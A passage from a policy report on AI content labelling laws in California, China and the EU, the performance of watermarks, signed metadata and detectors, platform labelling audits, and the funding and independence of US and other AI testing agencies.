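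Disability Rights California objected that some people who can't speak use AI voices, and a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. After that, the hidden disclosure must indicate whether the system is assistive technology. This answers the concern about presenting their words as synthetic but increases the risk of revealing their disability.

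### Surveillance and control of speech in China

Chinese officials present labelling as protection against deception. *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, in the state newspaper Global Times, cites deepfakes, fraud and academic dishonesty. Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) reported that the draft was meant to protect national security and public interests, goals that could cover far more than fraud.

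The hidden label contains a unique number but not the user's name. A company that keeps the right records can use the number to find the account behind a video, and China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires many online services to verify their users' real identities. Someone who asks for a copy without a visible label also leaves a log entry. A person who makes an AI satire of an official therefore has little chance of staying anonymous under the labelling rules, which the public security ministry helped write.

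Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, defends labelling at every stage from production to use. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes her as saying that the purpose is to eliminate false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user's experience. Labelling is milder than deletion, and the Measures don't order platforms to remove labelled content. Labels also help people who might otherwise be fooled by a cloned voice. But Zhang's defence depends on who decides what is harmful, and in China the internet regulator that enforces the labels also polices online speech.

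California requires a unique identifier too, so a provider there could also connect a picture to an account if it kept the records. But in California the verification tool generally can't reveal personal information without the person's express consent, and a provider can't demand more personal information than it strictly needs to comply. China's Measures contain no such limits, and they direct companies to share label information to help combat crime. China could drop the number that can be traced to an individual account and still keep the visible labels and platform checks, which do most to warn viewers.

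## How watermarks, signed metadata and detectors perform

The marking laws in Europe, China and California help readers only if a mark survives until somebody checks it. In September 2026 researchers posted AI-generated files on four large platforms, and the platforms labelled 61% of the posts, although nearly all the files carried a machine-readable mark. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 American and European policy documents and concludes that no method of identifying AI content is a "silver bullet". Each method fails in a different way, so a mandate has to fit the method and the medium.

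### What a signature proves

C2PA is both an industry coalition and its standard for signed metadata. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes a record that software builds and checks roughly like this:

1. When a program creates or exports a picture, it calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
2. The program writes statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and when. The hash is one of them.
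3. It gathers the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
4. The statements, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the program attaches to the file.
5. Later, another program checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate is trusted and still valid. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

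If someone alters the picture without signing it again, the two hashes differ and the check fails. An honest editor can add a new manifest, so a file may carry a history of its changes. C2PA recommends adding one only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and a short history is easier to check.

A successful check proves that the holder of a particular key signed this file and the statements attached to it, but not that the statements are true. Suppose a newspaper signs an old photograph of a flood with a caption saying it was taken yesterday. The check will succeed, and the reader will still be misled. C2PA bases trust on the identity of the signer, so a valid signature from an unknown company gives readers very little reason to trust the file.

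A missing manifest proves even less, because users can strip the record and platforms may lose it when they convert an upload to another format, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out. The standard can partly compensate with a looser link between the manifest and the picture. According to imgkey, a technical explainer site, this link is a watermark or fingerprint that survives moderate changes to the picture, whereas the hash fails after any change.

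### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A text watermark has to be in the words themselves to survive copying. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common type of watermark, before the model chooses each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a favoured list, then makes the model more likely to choose from that list. The list keeps changing, so no particular word reveals the watermark. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens came from them.

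*Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) traces the usual test to work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023:

z = (g − cT) / √(Tc(1 − c))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number from the favoured lists, and c is the share expected by chance. The top line is the excess over chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

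If each list contains half the vocabulary, c is 0.5. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should then have about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7. If it has 130:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. That is strong evidence of a watermark.

A text of 25 tokens is a sentence or two. The same 65% share comes to 16.25 tokens, which no real text can have exactly, but it allows a fair comparison:

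z = (16.25 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 1.5

An inspector who used a watermark score of 1.5 as the cutoff would wrongly flag about 1 in 15 human-written texts, or about 67,000 per million. A cutoff of 4.2 would reduce that to about a dozen per million.

At a constant 65% share, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double its score. Reaching a cutoff of 4 takes 178 tokens. A 25-token text would need 23 favoured tokens to reach that cutoff, and a nudge that strong would probably damage the writing. The EU's exemption for very short outputs is therefore sensible, because a better detector can't make up for the lack of evidence in a short text.

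*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a watermark is also easier to detect when the model has many plausible words to choose from. A model asked for the capital of France has one good answer, and the watermark can't steer it to another. A poem is therefore easier to mark than a standard legal clause of the same length.

The formula's error rates also need checking against real writing. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the count of favoured tokens follows a binomial distribution, which the bell curve matches well only for long texts. For 130 favoured tokens out of 200, an exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 75,000, compared with the formula's 1 in 90,000. Both figures treat the tokens as independent, but real texts have patterns. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that scores for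 unmarked text from language models departed from the bell curve. In tests reported in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), there were more false positives than the formula predicted. A regulator should therefore ask for a false-alarm rate measured on a large collection of human writing, not one that a company has only calculated.

### SynthID-Text and 20 million answers

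Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament instead of using a list of favoured tokens. It samples several candidates from the model, compares them in pairs using secret scores, and keeps the winners until one token is left. Over a long answer, the chosen tokens score higher than they would by chance.

In a live experiment with Google's Gemini chatbot, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*) sent a random share of questions to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an unmarked one. They analysed nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within what chance would explain. Google then put the watermark into regular use.

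The experiment showed that a company can watermark a popular chatbot without users noticing a loss of quality, but it didn't measure detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on smaller models answering a standard set of questions. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and found that watermarks were easier to detect in longer texts. They could also set the detector to leave uncertain texts unclassified, and it then caught 95% of the watermarked texts that it did classify.

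Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays by students and 1,000 by a watermarked chatbot, and the detector reaches a decision on all of them. Even at those rates, it correctly flags 950 chatbot essays and wrongly flags 100 student essays, so nearly one accusation in ten is false. A flag could justify talking to the student, but not punishing them.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing and paraphrasing weaken the watermark, and that attackers may be able to remove or forge it. Companies also have a commercial reason not to watermark. Fábrega and colleagues note reports that OpenAI chose not to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because people might use the product less. If customers prefer unmarked text, the only company that marks its output could lose them to competitors, which is a good reason to require all companies to mark theirs.

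### Marks in pictures and sound

An image watermark changes the values of many pixels very slightly, in a pattern that software can find. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that add the pattern to an image and newer ones that build it in as the model generates the picture. An audio watermark makes similar changes to a sound wave that are too faint for people to hear.

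A photograph has millions of pixels, so it has far more room for a watermark than a sentence does, and software can spread the mark across the whole picture. But compression saves space by discarding details people won't miss, and a hidden watermark is made of such details. A good watermark has to be strong enough to survive compression without becoming visible.

The September test gives some evidence that image watermarks can survive platform processing. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded files to platforms and then downloaded them. The platforms seemed to have stripped most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own. The researchers used only 17 files and tested ordinary processing, not deliberate attacks.

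Detection tools have performed worse when people deliberately tried to fool them. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detection tools from 13 companies. It found six and reported that it had fooled all but one.

Someone who adds a forged AI watermark to a genuine recording of a bribe could persuade people that the recording is fake. A signature protects better against forgery than a watermark does, as long as the signer keeps the key secret. A watermark's protection depends on how hard its pattern is to imitate.

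### Stored records

A provider can also store copies or fingerprints of its generator's output and compare suspicious content with them. This method adds nothing to the content that an attacker could remove, although large enough changes to the content will prevent a match.

A strict matching threshold misses edited copies, while a loose one may wrongly match a tourist's photograph of the Eiffel Tower to an AI-generated picture from the same angle. The records also cover only the provider's own output. For text, Dathathri and colleagues object that the method requires storing every conversation with the model, including private ones.

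### Detectors that need no mark

Detectors are software that looks for traces of AI in the content itself. They are the least dependable of the three methods, but they appeal to platforms and teachers because only they can identify output from a generator that adds neither a watermark nor signed metadata.

Dathathri and colleagues describe such text detectors as inconsistent. They do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of writing and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Developers have to keep retraining them, and detection may get harder as models write more like people. In June 2026 Indicator reported that a detector called Pangram misclassified rhyming AI text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that image detectors also do poorly on altered pictures and on pictures from unfamiliar generators.

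An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences. A detector might wrongly flag 1% of essays by native speakers and 5% of those by non-native speakers. If a tenth of the students were non-native speakers, the average would be 1.4%, and a school that saw only the average wouldn't know that non-native speakers were five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Published error rates should therefore be broken down by language, subject and generator.

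Even a low error rate produces many false labels on a large platform. If a detector is wrong about 0.5% of the million genuine photographs a platform receives each day, 5,000 get a false label daily. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such a mistake.

YouTube has since begun letting creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one that came from more reliable evidence, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. This is a sensible compromise because it gives a detector's guess less weight than a signature, though dishonest creators can abuse it.

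### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Three audits posted AI-generated content on social media and counted the labels:

| Audit | Content posted | Highest rate | Lowest rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | Pinterest, 55% | Not given by platform |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest, 67% | Instagram, 14% |
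| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files, on four platforms | Instagram, 82% | X, 41% |

In the first audit, platforms labelled about a third of the posts (169 of 516). Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator reported that labelling depended on which tool made the file, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. Meta was still not attaching C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai site, even though it helps run the coalition.

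Instagram's rise from 15 of 105 images to 14 of 17 files is too large to be luck. But the two audits used different generators and different ways of uploading, so it's hard to say how much Instagram itself improved. A good result in one audit doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. According to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March. In September it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

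Of the 17 files in the September audit, 15 carried a standard machine-readable mark. The platforms therefore missed many posts that they could have labelled just by reading that mark.

The results were worse for content that ordinary users had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 deepfakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of them, or 33% (95% interval about 20% to 48%). Deepfakes in the wider sample had a median of 160,000 views.

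The study has not been peer reviewed, and its three annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as a deepfake. They also required clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Many posts may have lost their marks before they reached the platform, which could explain the gap between 61% in the upload test and 33% here, but this couldn't be checked in the study.

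A label also has to be where people will see it. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's appeared on the post itself. Viewers had to open the description to find the others, and few are likely to do that. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of content over 29 days in October 2024. They clicked the label on nearly 6 million of those, or about 1 in 60.

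Labels rarely stay with a file when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere. TikTok was the only platform in the September audit that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. If the others did the same, the next platform wouldn't have to detect the content again.

### How labels affect readers

Labels make people more sceptical of misleading AI images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with images that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Across the two experiments, various labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A drop of 0.25 would move an average reader from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

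In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as "manipulated". It also had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. The laws mostly require this plainer kind of label, which describes how the content was made but not whether it is true.

Many readers confuse whether an image is AI-generated with whether the claim it illustrates is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But labels also made people doubt true claims that came with AI images. And when other posts had labels, people were more likely to believe false claims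 illustrated with real photographs. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Other experiments have also found that labelling some content makes people trust unlabelled content more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested Instagram-style posts in Germany. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and exposure to labels increased the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

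Some extra trust in unlabelled pictures is reasonable, but much less than people might think. Suppose 12 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels four of them. Eight of the remaining 96 are AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated falls from 12% to about 8%. If the platform labelled 11 of the 12, the chance would fall to about 1%. Labelling had a small side effect on unlabelled content in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, but that effect applies to nearly everything people see.

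Labels seem to have less influence on arguments than on pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. This is not very surprising, because an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it, whereas a picture works as evidence only if it is a real photograph.

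A warning may not undo the effect of a video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a fake confession to a crime or moral offence. The video continued to influence viewers even when they had been warned that it was a deepfake. The experiments were fairly small, with 175 to 275 participants in each, but they suggest that a label may not protect a politician's reputation.

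Readers can also mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and that belief cut demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points. Labels did little to correct the mistake. A signed record that proves where a photograph came from could therefore help a news agency more than a label on somebody else's fake.

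### Which methods are ready for a mandate

On the evidence above, no method meets all four conditions for a mandate in any medium:

| Method and medium | Measurable standard | Known error rates | Repeatable test | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata: images, video, audio | Yes, C2PA | Partly; losses vary by platform | Yes | Hard to forge, easy to remove |
| Signed metadata: text | Only for whole files | Not useful once someone copies the words | Yes, for whole files | Very weak |
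| Watermark: long text | Varies by company | Partly; formulas need checking on real writing | Only with the key or the company's tool | Weak against rewriting |
| Watermark: short text | Varies by company | Too high to be useful | Only with the key or the company's tool | Very weak |
| Watermark: images, video | Varies by company | Partly | Through the company's tool | Survives some uploads; weaker against attack |
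| Watermark: audio | Varies by company | Uncertain; the platform audits didn't test it | Through the company's tool | Uncertain |
| Stored records: all media | Varies by company | Depend on how close a match must be | Only with the company's help | Good for exact copies |
| Detectors without marks: all media | No agreed pass mark | Vary by writer, subject and generator | Yes, if the tool is public | Weak |

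Signed metadata is the strongest candidate for a mandate. A government could reasonably require generators to attach it and platforms to preserve and display it, because an inspector can test both duties with a few files. Image watermarks are a useful second layer, as in the EU code. For long text, a government could require generators to use watermarks and publish test results. Detectors that don't rely on watermarks or metadata are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding what a platform must label or whom a school should punish.

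### Problems without a good solution

Short text is the hardest case because it has too few words for a watermark to be detected reliably, and the other methods don't solve the problem. A provider could store every short reply its model writes to check posts against, but "See you at six" will match messages from thousands of people who never used AI. For short posts, the law may have to rely on publishers to disclose where the text came from.

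Open-weight models are still a gap too. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce watermarking on models that people run themselves.

Detection would be far easier to use if one tool covered many generators. Rijsbosch and colleagues needed four tools to check their 17 files. In a sign of some progress, they found Google's SynthID mark in files from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google. But a public tool is also available to people who want to defeat it, and if the tool is secret, the public has to trust whoever runs it. Regulators could give journalists and investigators a more detailed tool than the public gets, provided that an independent party tests both.

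A mark that identifies a person can expose a whistleblower as easily as a fraudster. C2PA lets software redact a statement from a record, and the next manifest shows the redaction. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* instead proposes embedding information about the user in the content, so that investigators can trace misuse under controlled conditions. Like the traceable numbers in China's labels, this would mainly help the police and do little for readers. Its safety depends on who can read the mark and whether they need a court's approval.

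## The agencies that check compliance

Few government bodies both test AI models and have legal power over their developers. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, have no such power and rely on developers to give them access to models. Officials in California, New York and Illinois can seek fines, but they work mainly from documents that developers send them. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because it can demand access to a model, test it and fine the company.

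| Body | What it can demand | What it can do about a breach | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Nothing; developers give access by agreement | Nothing directly | Guidance, but no new assessments of named models since June 2026 |
| NIST's DNA screening programme | Tests of screeners and suppliers that want federally funded customers | Refuse to verify a screener; funding agencies penalise buyers | Summary results of its monthly tests |
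| UK AISI | Nothing; developers give access by agreement | Nothing directly | Some test results |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to models | Fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrict or recall a model | A list of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act requires |
| EU national authorities | Records of how companies mark and label content | Fine a company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Varies by country |
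| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Developers' frameworks; from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports; it can also write rules | The state can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developers' frameworks and transparency reports |
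| Illinois' emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports and audit reports | Seek fines | Developers' frameworks and redacted audit reports |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Labelling materials, when companies file their algorithms | Punish violations under other laws | The labels themselves |
| Sources | Associated Press; NTI; GovBuddy | Cornelißen; Faegre Drinker; Morrison Foerster | Hoodline; AGORA |

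According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, CAISSI could pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or laboratory work. The other bodies' spending on checking AI would be hard to isolate, because an emergency office, a financial regulator and China's internet regulator all have many other duties.

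### CAISSI without a permanent director

CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed the first in April, within days of hiring him. The Associated Press says officials fired him, while *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says they asked him to resign. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's quarrel with the company. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISSI's acting director since then.

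In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order on frontier AI. Its staff continued to test models for the government. The White House also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Agencies reportedly finished designing the order's voluntary framework on 1 August, so the original reason for the pause is now weaker. But the centre did not resume publishing its assessments, and in August Congress began asking why.

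The centre still publishes general guidance. In October it issued the practices for handling incidents during tests, with feedback from members of a NIST consortium, according to The Vanguard USA. On 24 November it released a draft guide, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) A common method for measuring uplift would be very useful, since testers now use different ones. But a hospital or state official who wants to know whether a particular model is safe needs results for that model, and the main public source of those results is now the company that sells it.

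The centre can reasonably keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. But it could still publish the method, the score and the margin of error and leave out the working attack, much as Irregular did in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

### Moving closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October that cites The Information, describes a more formal plan under which three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White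 House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

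Pressure could also work against a company. The administration has fought publicly with Anthropic, and if a White House-run centre reported a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the report was prompted by a real flaw or by the dispute. Publishing the evidence would help them judge, so the halt in assessments does more damage now than it would have done under an independent director.

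Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small unit inside a standards institute is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model does little good if nobody with authority reads it. But the budget was still $10 million when the Associated Press described the new arrangement. The centre has already lost its public reports, and the benefits are still mostly hoped for.

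CAISI wasn't entirely independent before this. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) points out that Lutnick had made it "industry's primary point of contact" in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. It is awkward for a body that defends American AI companies abroad to also test them at home. Lutnick also complained at the time that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security" (Capacity Media, *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*), a year before security officials halted the centre's publications.

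OpenAI has lobbied to strengthen CAISI and give it more resources. The company may want good testing, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, a civilian partner it already knows, to security agencies that might delay a release.

### NIST's new duties on DNA

The screening policy of November 2026 gives NIST most of the technical work, from writing the standards to red-teaming suppliers. Some of this extends NIST's existing work on standards and databases. All of it depends on available funding, and 王 reports that the government has not provided enough money for the standards and databases.

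Writing a standard is a large job that NIST mostly does once, but red-teaming has to continue indefinitely. Each realistic exercise needs an invented customer, a plausible order and someone to follow up the supplier's response. If NIST placed four test orders a year with each of 100 suppliers, at $5,000 an order including staff time, it would spend $2 million a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026) would authorise a modest $5 million a year for NIST's work on nucleic acid screening from fiscal 2027 to 2031. In this example, disguised orders would use 40% of that. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's text dates from June, five months before the policy, so its drafters can't have based the sum on NIST's new duties.

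If funding falls short, red-teaming will probably be cut first. Suppliers can't qualify without a standard and a verified screener, so they would complain if NIST delayed either. Few people outside NIST would notice if it placed 40 disguised orders for red-teaming instead of 400. The system would then look complete but would depend on suppliers' honesty after the initial checks, much as it did under the 2024 framework.

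NIST also has a conflict of interest. If its red team gets a dangerous order past a screener that NIST has verified, it exposes NIST's mistake as well as the developer's. The Federation of American Scientists raised a similar objection to the NSA, which both sets and applies the standard for frontier models. An outside tester would reduce the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already called for third-party assessments that "test real-world performance under pressure" to replace suppliers' own statements.

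### What more money would not fix

CAISSI cannot examine an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, unless the developer agrees. That would remain true even if Congress multiplied its budget by eight. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the work of the American road-safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. A road-safety agency can buy finished cars from a dealer, but developers do not sell unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

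Testers also depend on developers in less obvious ways. In June, Anthropic promised government testers staff and computing power. These are useful, but an examiner who needs the company's engineers to run the next test has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Staffing is another difficulty. The NSA's benchmark of hacking ability is classified, so a skilled recruit can't work on it without a security clearance, which can take months. Developers recruit from the same small group of specialists and can pay more. People also move easily between agencies and developers, and the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues includes contributors who have done so. Such moves can spread expertise, but an official who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it.

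Some tests have no settled method that an agency could buy. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step. For a long task, that may mean reading thousands of actions.

Time is the hardest constraint, because developers release models faster than some tests can run. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October and GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days later, on 17 November. SecureBio also took 18 days after first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to finish a report that covered only biology. An eight-week laboratory trial starting on 30 October would have ended on 25 December, more than five weeks after the newer model came out.

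Even a shorter test can cause a queue. If two developers submit models on the same day and a single government team needs 18 days for each, the team would finish the second on day 36, after the 30 days of access that Trump's order allows. Funding a second team would help. More money would help much less with a laboratory trial, because it can't make cells and viruses grow faster.

### Fees, auditors, shared tests and a statute

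Developers could pay for their own oversight, as American drug companies partly pay for the review of new medicines. A fee of $1 million on each of 20 models a year would triple CAISSI's budget to $30 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, each fee would be 0.2% of revenue. However, fees suit compulsory review better than voluntary testing. If testing is voluntary, a fee gives developers another reason to decline, and an agency that needs the income has a reason to please them.

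Any fee for verifying DNA screeners would need to exempt free systems such as SecureDNA. Hopkins warns about the burden on small suppliers, and fees would add to it.

Agencies would add capacity faster by using outside assessors than by hiring. The Federation of American Scientists favours using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on income from the developers they would assess. The centres would do the technical work and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision, an arrangement the government already uses to approve cloud services. The extra stage would take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have staff and secure buildings.

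This is a better model than auditors whom developers choose and pay. The Associated Press notes that the big AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that somebody has to check the evaluators, which CAISSI could do by repeating a sample of their tests. The sample could include tests under the White House Accord. The administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

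Governments could also share the work. American, British and EU agencies already test some of the same companies' models. If one agency concentrated on biology and another on hacking, each could test more thoroughly in the same number of days. The agencies would first have to accept one another's methods. For DNA, Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with international ISO standards, which would make results easier to compare. Sharing is harder for AI models because the American hacking benchmark is classified. A weakness that one agency missed could also go unnoticed in every country that relied on its report.

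A statute would do the most to protect CAISSI's independence. White House officials were able to stop its public assessments just by telling it to. Congress could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish a summary of each test within a set number of days, and let it withhold only details that would help an attacker. Publishing results the centre already has would cost little. The American AI Security Act would make access to models compulsory, but it would send them to the NSA, which is used to working in secret.

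The Senate's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would write independent checks on DNA screening into law, using audits and adversarial testing to assess suppliers, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A later president couldn't cancel those checks by revising a policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. But Congress would still set the budget each year, and could cut the staff who do the testing while leaving the legal duty to test in place.
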